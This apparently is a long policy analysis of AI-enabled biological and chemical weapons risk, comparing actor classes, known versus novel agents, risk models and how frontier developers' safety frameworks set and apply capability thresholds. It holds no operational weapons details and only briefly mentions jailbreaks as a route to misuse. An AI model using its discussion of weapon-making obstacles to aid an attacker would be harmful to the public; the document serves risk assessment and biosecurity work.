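Either result is possible, depending on how many steps the task takes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one strong actor passes each step 90% of the time, 10,000 weak actors each pass each step 30% of the time, and all of them try. With ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 35% of the time, and the weak actors together can expect about 0.06 successes. With two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81% of the time, but the weak actors can expect 900 successes. A technology that removes steps, or makes them much easier, therefore increases the share of the risk that comes from weak actors.

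Montague points out that a single very hard step could overturn a conclusion about which actors are most dangerous. Righetti quotes Montague's view that lone individuals lack the resources and that small organizations with an ideological motive "remain the most relevant potential actors".

Past state programs support the capability view less than one might expect. Ouagrham-Gormley's book on biological weapons programs argues that the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs produced little of military value, and a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog agrees. Righetti gives spending estimates for these programs that range from $30 million in South Africa to $35 billion in the Soviet Union. However, armies want weapons that they can store, aim and control, so a program could fail by that standard and still produce something that could kill a great many people.

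Righetti instead replies that moderately resourced groups and expert individuals can plausibly make pandemic pathogens already, so near-term AI may change their chances less than a novice's. Esvelt's experts account for little of the added harm for the same reason. The argument is strongest for known agents, because a capable team might still gain a great deal from help with a new one.

Others believe that intent matters most, because few people who could cause mass death want to. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, described several barriers in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, including tacit knowledge and an inherited cultural prohibition on using biology as a weapon. Righetti's review of the literature adds that most terrorists want attention or political concessions more than as many deaths as possible, and that simpler methods serve them better. An infectious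 disease would also kill their own supporters, and he notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists toward weapons that don't spread. Similar reasoning applies to states, which have their own populations to protect and can expect retaliation.

The main objection is that a few exceptions may be enough. Righetti points to doomsday and anti-natalist beliefs, and notes that lone attackers may care less about collateral deaths because they have fewer allies to protect. Motives also change over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so a rate based on the earlier years would have been far too low for the later ones.

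Intent also depends partly on capability. Someone who expects to work for a year with a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects to work for three months with a 20% chance. Righetti gives biology PhDs a higher rate of attempts partly for this reason and partly because they are more aware of the possibility. So even if few people want mass death, more might try to cause it if doing so became easier.

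### Whether AI has added much to any class so far

If models do not raise anyone's chance of success or change the other terms, they add no harm for any class of actor, and the dispute about who matters most has no practical consequence. Some skeptics hold roughly this view. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a forum post, summarizes their point that a terrorist could eventually do with Google Scholar whatever he does with a language model. The post replies that capability is better measured by the time and effort a task takes than as something an actor either has or lacks. A model that saves months of reading gives a chance of success to an impatient person who would otherwise have given up.

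Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the skeptics some support for the models of that time. Experts who tried to extract help from the model found minimal uplift for low-to-medium resourced actors compared with the web, mostly in time saved. Outside testers found it might save time for technically trained users but had minimal, "and sometimes negative", value for people with less training. Where the value was negative, a beginner would have done better searching without the model, which would make the third term in the formula negative.

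These results describe one model from November 2025 and mostly come from judging its answers. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the following year, found that novices gained on computer-based work, so the skeptical view is strongest for physical tasks and older models. The Gemini tests also suggest that trained people may benefit before beginners do. Esvelt's argument would require the reverse, with models helping large numbers of people who currently can't succeed.

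### Attacks by non-state actors

The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event database records attempts by individuals and groups to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used it to help health systems prepare for such events. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a medical review, cites a study that counted 565 events between 1990 and 2020, of which 67% (about 380) involved chemical agents and 13% (about 73) biological ones. It also reports that such weapons featured in only 0.2% of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019.

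Righetti used a later copy of the database, with 581 attempts to obtain a weapon.

| Attempts in the database | Number | Obtained a weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| All others | 499 | 242 | 48% |
| Biological, by individuals | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| Biological, all others | 82 | 16 | 20% |

Righetti gives the figures for all attempts, for individuals and for biological weapons, and the rows for "all others" come from subtraction. Individuals made only 14% of the attempts, even though they vastly outnumber groups. They were also about half as likely as the others to obtain a weapon, which fits the view that capability matters. For biological weapons alone, individuals did as well as everyone else, but with 10 successes in one row and 16 in the other, that could easily be chance.

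The table counts actors who obtained a weapon, whether or not they killed many people with it. Righetti also warns that the database probably overstates success rates, because attempts that failed early are less likely to appear in it. According to the research he cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Chemical attacks have caused far more injuries, including 5,500 when Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995.

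This record is good evidence that mass death by such means is rare, and it supports the view that lack of intent or difficulty stops most people from causing it. It can't separate the two explanations, because people who never tried may not have wanted to or may not have expected to succeed. It also excludes states, and most of it predates useful AI models. A class of actors that has never succeeded may be the one a model could help most, so its lack of past success doesn't prove that it will add little risk.

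### The 2001 anthrax letters

Five of the nine deaths came from one set of attacks in September and October 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. Another 17 people fell ill.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense institute in Maryland, and that he acted alone. Its case rested partly on genetic tests that linked the spores to a flask in his care, and on his unusual hours in the laboratory and his behavior. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010.

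Several of Ivins's former colleagues doubted that he could have made the material without anyone noticing. In 2011 the National Research Council, which reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The council didn't assess the rest of the investigation or say Ivins was innocent. Righetti, like many writers, calls him "suspected".

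If the FBI was right, a single expert with legitimate access to the agent carried out the deadliest biological terrorist attack of those five decades. He had very little money of his own to spend on it, but his employer had supplied the training, equipment and material.

The case is mixed evidence for the argument about intent. It shows that a capable insider may attack, but some of the letters told their recipients to take penicillin, and investigators suggested that the sender wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine. Neither detail suggests someone trying to kill as many people as possible. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that Swiss scientists rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats, and that the letters were the only large-scale case of research-related misuse they could name.

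The 2001 anthrax letters give little support for an AI threshold for experts. Whoever sent them already had the relevant knowledge, so a chatbot would have added almost nothing to the chance of success. A careful employer or a control on access to the agent might have done more to prevent the attack. An expert insider can therefore be one of the most dangerous actors and still account for very little of the harm that a model adds.

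### Models that split the risk by class

Righetti's report applies the same distinction between total and added risk to future AI. It estimates the chance that an individual, or a group of up to five people, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It compares today's risk with the risk in a scenario where a model raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who could make a known virus, and also gives them competent help with planning.

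| Righetti's estimates, before → with the model | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would then overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
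| Share of the risk without the model | about 74% | about 19% | about 6% |
| Share of the risk the model adds | about 12% | about 67% | about 20% |

The last two rows come from multiplying his rounded central estimates. Without the model, the small group of PhDs accounts for about three quarters of the risk. Most of the risk the model adds comes from STEM graduates, because there are so many of them and their chance of success rises elevenfold. A developer who ranked actors by added risk instead of today's risk would therefore put STEM graduates, who are already named in the lower thresholds, ahead of PhDs.

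About half of the STEM graduates' contribution depends on Righetti's assumption that twice as many of them would try if success became easier. If attempt rates stayed the same, the total added risk would fall by nearly half, although STEM graduates would still contribute the most. The increase in attempts is the least certain term in the model, and no laboratory trial can measure it.

Overall, Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% today and 1.05% in the scenario. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a range from about 1,200 to 305,000. He also asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters for their estimates. Their medians were close to his for today's risk and somewhat lower for the scenario, at 0.6% and 8,000 deaths. The experts included Kathleen Vogel, who has long emphasized tacit knowledge, but the answers are anonymous, so hers can't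 be identified. The reviewers had read a draft with his figures before giving their own, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

Righetti's model compares only classes of individuals, not larger groups or states, so it can't settle whether the number of actors or their capability matters more. He chose individuals partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to help. He describes his figure as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk.

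Modeling of cyberattacks has not produced a clear ranking of actors either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated risk in nine scenarios from the number of actors, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios, and all four factors contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

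*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes all such attempts as at an early stage and presents an alternative for rare events with little data. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, which together give a level of risk. Coarse bands avoid false precision, but the results can still be sensitive to a single estimate. A tenfold change in one term reordered the classes in the invented example, and a change of that size could easily move a scenario from one band to the next.

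Google can use such estimates most directly, because its weapons threshold explicitly refers to expected harm. Google DeepMind calls its figures "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are lacking, and uses them to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. A panel of experts then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, drawing on the test results as a whole.

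## Choosing between floor and ceiling, and between known and novel agents

A model can increase expected harm by helping more people succeed or by making each success more harmful. These effects are usually called lowering the floor and raising the ceiling. The floor is the least skill a person needs to cause a given harm, and the ceiling is the worst harm the most capable actors can cause. Thresholds that name novices are mostly about the floor, while those that name experts and new weapons are mostly about the ceiling.

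### Sandbrink's distinction and how far it still holds

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, linked each effect to a different kind of software in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Language models learn from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot, so they mainly give more people abilities that experts already have. Biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new proteins or, eventually, other biological agents, so they mainly extend what skilled people can do. If both improve, many people can cause worse harms than are possible today.

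Sandbrink called much of this speculative. His historical evidence about the floor came from weapons programs that failed partly because they lacked knowledge a chatbot might supply. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack, also tried to make biological weapons, and one explanation for its failure is that its lead biologist, who had a PhD in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent. Sandbrink's other examples, an al-Qaeda microbiologist and Iraq's weapons researchers, also had scientific training. These cases suggest that a model might have helped trained people with known agents, but they are weak evidence about beginners.

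He also expected the two kinds of software to converge. Language models might let people run design tools in plain English, or become better designers than the tools. The first has largely happened. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general models could operate specialized tools to redesign a viral protein on a computer. The team, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, divided the work into a planning task and eight steps, and left the hazardous details out of the paper. Seven of the 15 models refused every task, so their ability is unknown. Of the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best.

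| Average score, out of 1 | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Developing a design strategy | Not tested | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The 11 experts had only an hour for the planning task, which may partly explain their low score. The models did worst at developing a strategy, which required them to combine biological theory with evidence from past studies. Cai and colleagues estimate a model's chance of completing the whole workflow by multiplying its success rates on the eight steps. This gives about 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the test supplied correct answers from earlier steps. No novices took part and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the study shows that models could run much of the software in 2025, but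 not that a beginner could use them to do an expert's work.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on designing mutations. Their pooled risk score rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 after several rounds with them. Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47, while Claude Opus 5 gained only 0.004. According to the paper, repeated rounds bring models toward a ceiling set by the tools' feedback, so models that start weaker gain the most. That fits Sandbrink's division of labor, in which the tools set the ceiling and the general model helps its user reach it. However, Opus 5 finished at about 0.38, below the pooled score, so something other than the tools probably held it back.

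OpenAI now offers a general model as a specialized biology model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6, released on October 30, has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and received no extra training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. The reported results compare GPT-Rosalind-6 with other OpenAI models, so they don't show whether a general model can match dedicated design tools. But it's no longer safe to assume that a general model affects only the floor.

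Developers of general models also can't control the ceiling by holding back their own design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Sandbrink noted in 2023 that developers often released design tools openly. A general model can therefore make a person more dangerous by helping them use a tool someone else built.

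The two effects also multiply. In an invented example, a lower floor makes successful attacks ten times as frequent and a higher ceiling makes each one ten times as deadly. Either change alone would raise expected deaths from 1 a year to 10, adding 9. Both together would raise them to 100, adding 99. An assessor who measured each effect separately and added the results would expect only 18 additional deaths a year.

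### What each cell of the grid would mean

Most weapons thresholds specify an agent as well as an actor. Known agents are documented biological or chemical threats, and novel agents are new threats or existing ones with new properties. Pairing each type of agent with novices or experts gives four possible thresholds.

| | Known agent | Novel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Many more people gain an ability that some experts already have | Beginners gain an ability that nobody has yet |
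| Expert | Trained people succeed sooner or more often at something that some of them could already do | Trained people gain an ability that nobody has yet |

The novice–known threshold corresponds to the floor. Because others have already made the agent, an assessor knows what success would look like and can compare a model's advice with the published record. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus on such a threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), calling it "non-expert uplift".

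An expert–known threshold would be easier to cross, because a trained person may need only a little help. It would give the earliest warning but also catch many models that are ordinary research assistants, since a model that saves a vaccine researcher time may do the same for a malicious researcher. Righetti's estimates make this threshold a low priority for individuals, though larger groups might gain more. Sandbrink's historical cases belong in this cell too.

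The expert–novel threshold concerns the ceiling. It covers harms worse than any on record, but assessors have nothing established to compare a model's ideas with. Making a proposed agent to test whether it works would create the danger the threshold is meant to prevent.

A threshold for helping novices make novel agents would add no warning beyond the thresholds for novices with known agents and experts with novel ones. A model that could help a novice make a novel agent from start to finish could also help an expert do so, and could almost certainly help the novice make a known agent, so it would already have crossed both of those thresholds. Crossing the novice–novel threshold could still justify stricter safeguards, because the model would have both lowered the floor and raised the ceiling.

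A model can cross the novice–known threshold without crossing the expert–novel one, and vice versa. One model might teach published science well but produce no useful new ideas. Another might propose good designs that only a specialist could understand or carry out. A developer that adopts only one of these thresholds could miss a model that crosses the other.

### Three early frameworks on the grid

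OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each wrote early thresholds that combined skill and novelty, but they filled different cells.

| Cell | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, known | High for people with basic training; Critical for anyone | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | CB 1, for medium-impact weapons |
| Novice, novel | Not named, though High could cover it | None | None |
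| Expert, known | Medium | None | CB 2, for high-impact weapons |
| Expert, novel | High for any novel threat; Critical for a highly dangerous one | Bio expert enablement level 1 | CB 3, for high-impact weapons |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Medium if it helped experts create known threats. OpenAI considered this risk limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". A model reached High if it let an expert develop a novel threat, or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let someone with basic training create a threat. Changing either the type of threat or the person helped therefore raised the level by one step. A model reached Critical if it let an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, let anyone create a known one, or could complete the work without human intervention.

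OpenAI's Critical wording for untrained people included the word "known", but its High wording for people with basic training didn't. Read literally, High therefore also covered helping a beginner make something new. That probably made no practical difference, since a model that could do this would also have crossed the expert part of High.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) used only the two combinations of user and threat that don't imply each other. One level covered a model that significantly enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats. The other covered a model that significantly enabled an expert, defined as someone with a PhD or above, to develop novel biological threats that could cause a severe incident. Google DeepMind called both "level 1", so neither ranked above the other. Its explanation of the expert level mentioned accidents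 as well as attacks, which means the expert need not have been malicious.

Meta (2025) added a third attribute, impact, in its *Frontier AI Framework*. CB 1 covered low- and moderate-skill actors with known medium-impact weapons. CB 2 covered high-skilled actors with high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones, and CB 3 covered high-skilled actors with high-impact weapons that had novel capabilities. Meta's scenarios used small cells for CB 1, a well-resourced group for CB 2 and a group with "extensive resources" for CB 3, so the actors' resources increased along with their skill.

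Meta changed impact and skill together, so none of its outcomes covered beginners who obtain a known high-impact weapon. A model that helped them do so would presumably cross CB 1, but CB 1 describes a lesser harm. Yet in Righetti's scenario, beginners with a known, very deadly virus accounted for most of the added risk.

### What later versions dropped

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it kept High for novices with known threats and Critical for experts with highly dangerous novel ones. It dropped the Medium level, which covered experts with known threats, as well as the criteria for untrained people and for experts who develop novel threats that aren't highly dangerous.

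The last of these changes dropped weak novel threats, which OpenAI had included in 2023 because it considered them "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". Under the 2025 wording, a model that helped an expert make a weak novel threat, but gave novices little help, could stay below both levels. The change is defensible, since a weak new agent may be less dangerous than a well-known one and a developer shouldn't have to restrict a model only because it helps with something new. But a company that waits for a highly dangerous novel threat may have less time to prepare.

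Google replaced the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists further versions in September 2025 and April 2026. A single critical level for weapons, which names low-to-medium resourced actors and refers to expected harm, has replaced the amateur and expert levels. Google therefore no longer has to decide whether an agent is novel, but it also has no separate critical level for experts who gain a new ability.

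Meta dropped the least. The second version of its framework, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps all three outcomes and adds chemical weapons to CB 2. A scenario in which small cells increase the impact of otherwise minor attacks replaces one in which they reliably carry out complex laboratory work. Meta also made its strictest level easier to reach. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without it. Now it's enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. The old test would rarely have applied to experts and known agents, because experts usually have other ways to get help.

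### Why developers pair the novel agent with the expert

Sandbrink thought designing a dangerous new pathogen would take "significant skills, time, and resources" even with AI tools. A novice who follows a documented procedure can compare their results with those others have reported, but someone working on a new agent has no such record and must judge whether an unexpected result is a mistake, a failed design or a success. Much of expertise is the ability to make that judgment. Experience with the software also helps. Among the experts Cai and colleagues tested, those who had used such tools averaged 0.94 on running the design tool, while those with only the minimum qualifications averaged 0.72.

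The pairing also follows from how developers measure uplift. Experts have more to gain from help with new agents than with known ones, while novices would gain a lot even from help with a known agent.

This pairing could weaken in two ways. Sandbrink warned that design tools might themselves lower the floor if their designs worked without laboratory testing. A model that could also interpret results would replace some of the expert's judgment.

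### Whether known or novel agents deserve more attention

One reason to concentrate on known agents is that attackers know they work, which removes much of the uncertainty that might discourage someone from starting. Many more people are likely to attempt something documented than to begin original research. Novel agents are also harder to make, and designs that look good on a computer can fail in the laboratory. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that researchers normally test such designs experimentally before trusting them.

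But defenders know the record too. Doctors may recognize a known agent, governments may have vaccines or treatments for it, and suppliers can check orders for genetic material against lists of dangerous organisms. These defenses vary a great deal between agents, so a known agent isn't necessarily controlled. But a novel agent could avoid all of them. Sandbrink expected design tools to weaken checks based on such lists, and OpenAI's 2023 draft described defenses against catastrophic new threats as "much weaker or nonexistent".

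A novel agent could also be worse than any natural one, and more useful to states. Sandbrink points out that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might harm its own troops, and that Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. If design made such weapons more predictable, more states might want them, which would increase attempts as well as harm in the risk formula.

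A developer who expects most attempts to involve documented agents will therefore focus on the floor, but one who assigns even a small probability to an unprecedented epidemic will focus on the ceiling, because such an epidemic could kill enough people to outweigh its low probability. With so little known about attempts, abandoning either threshold seems unwise.

The boundary between known and novel agents is also unclear, for example when someone has made an existing agent more harmful. Google DeepMind's 2024 explanation of its novel level included "enhancements" to the most dangerous agents. Meta put an agent upgraded to match a known high-impact one in CB 2, alongside known weapons, and required "significant new capabilities" for CB 3. A single project could therefore count as novel for one company and known for another. Anthropic's upper threshold instead describes the damage. *CB Threat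 Models*, an unofficial summary, quotes it as covering weapons with potential damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". An assessor then has to predict the scale of harm, which is also difficult, but doesn't have to decide how different an agent must be to count as new.

### Do the two axes move together?

The grid is most useful if models can advance on one axis without the other. Critics can reasonably object that general models improve at everything. Better reasoning makes a model both a better tutor and a better designer, and the same model can now run tools that others have built. The novice uplift study found that models often raised novices to expert level on computer-based tasks, and such a novice might then use the same model to attempt an expert's next step. If models cross the novice–known and expert–novel thresholds within a few months of each other, the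 lower threshold gives little warning of the upper one.

So far the gap seems real, at least by OpenAI's assessment. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed OpenAI's indicative marks for High on three of four biological evaluations, after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. OpenAI still placed the model below Critical, and cautioned that the tests measure particular abilities and don't fully examine the model's capacity to cause biological harm. The weak design strategies of the 2025 models are consistent with this, since strategy is closer than finding information to what an expert would need for a novel agent.

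But a gap between thresholds can close without a new model. On *DRYLAB-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 made its large gain through access to tools and repeated feedback, so testing the model alone would have underestimated it. The two axes may converge on a computer well before they do in a laboratory, because someone still has to make and test the better design.

Meta has partly allowed for this in its second framework. In 2025 it listed "use of biodesign tools" among the capabilities that would enable a new weapon. It now lists the "design and execution of workflows" with those tools, which is closer to what Cai and colleagues measured. Cai and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to novices, general researchers and specialists who haven't used the design tools, with and without a model. Repeating that comparison with each new generation of models would show whether the gap between novices and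 experts is closing, which testing models alone can't do.

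## Setting the first trigger at help for novices

Anthropic and OpenAI now both set their first weapons threshold at the point where a model helps people with little training make weapons that others have already made.

Anthropic's main argument for setting the first trigger at help for novices was that a model offering such help "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage", as it wrote in its May 2025 policy. It also saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate. That month it stopped requiring its security controls to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than the theft of the model's weights.

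OpenAI similarly describes the risk at its High level as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical threats. It reserves its Critical level for threats with "no ready precedent".

Lack of skill is also a major obstacle for beginners today. Righetti estimates that only about 1% of the STEM graduates who could afford a small laboratory could make a known virus. Materials may be less of an obstacle than they used to be. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points to cheaper synthetic DNA, standardized kits and easily available equipment. If that is right, know-how accounts for more of the remaining difficulty, and a chatbot can supply at least some of that know-how.

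Models were also likely to reach this level before they could help anyone with a new agent, because explaining and troubleshooting published work is easier than judging work that nobody has tried.

Other developers agree more about covering biological risk than about which actors to consider. According to Anthropic's review, every frontier developer's safety framework mentioned biological risk by July 2025. But Zhang's survey found that some of these frameworks do not specify whom a model would help with weapons.

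### The wording at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) described both models and the safeguards around them. In October 2024, the company separated the two, using capability thresholds to mark when safeguards had to become stronger and ASL standards to describe the safeguards. Anthropic matched the ASL-3 standard to its first weapons threshold, which it called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The current policy calls the threshold "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", and Anthropic's reports on its models shorten this to CB-1.

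| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | The same words |
| Help and task | "significantly help" them "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | The same words |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Scale of harm | Not stated | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
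| Response | Anthropic must apply ASL-3 | Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| If the company is unsure | It acts as though the model has crossed the threshold | Its Risk Reports discuss whether it believes a model has crossed |

The 2025 wording covered help with any chemical weapon, even a poison that could kill only a handful of people. The current wording excludes such cases, but what else it excludes depends on what "catastrophic" means. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Hardly any known chemical weapon could cause harm on that scale in a beginner's hands. Anthropic probably means something less severe here, because its threshold for novel weapons already covers events comparable to COVID-19. It gives no figure, so two careful assessors could disagree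 about whether a given weapon counts.

OpenAI's High threshold requires help that "enables" novices to create a known threat, which literally means that the novice can succeed. Anthropic's "significantly help" could apply to a model that makes a novice several times more likely to succeed, even if most novices still fail. OpenAI also judges the whole biological and chemical category mainly by biology tests, because biological threats could do more damage, so it might miss a model that helps novices only with chemical weapons.

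### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Early in 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards but warned that its next models might. It began to put the safeguards in place, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes, and in May 2025 released Claude Opus 4, the first model under them.

Anthropic activated the protections for Opus 4 without having found that the model crossed the threshold. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. It later explained that, because of rising test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training. Within a year, its models had gone from trailing world-class specialists to comfortably beating them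 on a test of virology troubleshooting. People with access to Claude also wrote much better plans for obtaining a biological weapon than people with only the internet. These results didn't show that a beginner could carry out such a plan in a laboratory, and Anthropic didn't claim that they did.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He had in mind a "novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995. McVeigh had no science degree, so he was less qualified than the undergraduate in Anthropic's threshold. If the real concern is people like him, tests on science graduates may overstate how much help a model would give.

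The decision also drew criticism. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had activated ASL-3 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked. Anthropic's changelog dates the decision to drop the promise to March 2025, two months before the activation. The critics were only partly right that ASL-4 was undefined. By May 2025 Anthropic had described the next capability threshold, which concerned help for state programs, and said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, but it had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

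In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology, though it expected this to change soon. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI called the concern "novice uplift".

On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that could do multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats "this launch" as High, which suggests that the judgment covered the model together with its tools. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice "to create severe biological harm". That standard for High is slightly stricter than the one in OpenAI's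 framework, under which the novice only has to create a known threat.

### Acting when a level can't be ruled out

Under the policy rule that Anthropic applied, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic introduced the rule in October 2024 because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or raise false alarms.

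The rule matters because showing that a model is dangerous takes different evidence from showing that it is safe. If a model fails basic questions about laboratory work, its developer can be fairly sure that it won't enable a beginner to make a weapon, and such tests are quick and cheap. If the model passes, the developer loses that reassurance but still doesn't know whether a beginner would succeed with its help. Finding out takes people, a laboratory and months of work. Models improve in the meantime, so a company that waited for proof would probably release several of them without safeguards first.

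A simple calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards cost about the same whether it has or not, but they prevent harm only if it has. They are therefore worth having when:

p × harm prevented if the model has crossed > cost of the safeguards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a model had crossed the threshold, safeguards would prevent harm worth 50 times their cost. The safeguards are then worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the model has crossed, is above 2%. A company that waited until its model was more likely than not to have crossed would leave the model unprotected whenever p was between 2% and 50%.

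But the calculation can justify almost anything if the assumed harm is large enough, so the rule needs a standard for ruling a threshold out. Anthropic's standard was that the model be "sufficiently far" below it. Its first policy had included a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support it, which left the decision mostly to judgment. That judgment gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

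The rule has other drawbacks. A company may impose safeguards that its model doesn't need and never find out. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but in September 2025 it still described them as precautionary. A legislator who reads that a model is "High" for biological weapons could also reasonably think the developer found that it helps novices make them, when the developer may mean only that it couldn't rule this out.

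A company with no safeguards ready also has a strong motive to decide that it has ruled out the threshold, because otherwise it would have to delay its release. Anthropic could be cautious about Opus 4 because it had spent months preparing the safeguards. The problem is worse at higher levels, where the safeguards are more expensive. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out its Critical level for cyberattacks, the consequences were greater than for ChatGPT agent, because Critical requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Within a month, OpenAI was calling Astra its first Critical model, which is some evidence that the early alarm was justified.

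OpenAI uses the same cautious logic when it counts a model's refusals as correct answers. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly in OpenAI's October 2026 test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 85.0%, above OpenAI's indicative mark of 80% for High.

### Where the newest models stand

Both companies now treat their leading models as past the novice threshold but below the next one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, the company's label for novel weapons. Treating the model this way does not mean anyone has shown that beginners could succeed with its help. OpenAI likewise places GPT-Rosalind-6 at High but not Critical.

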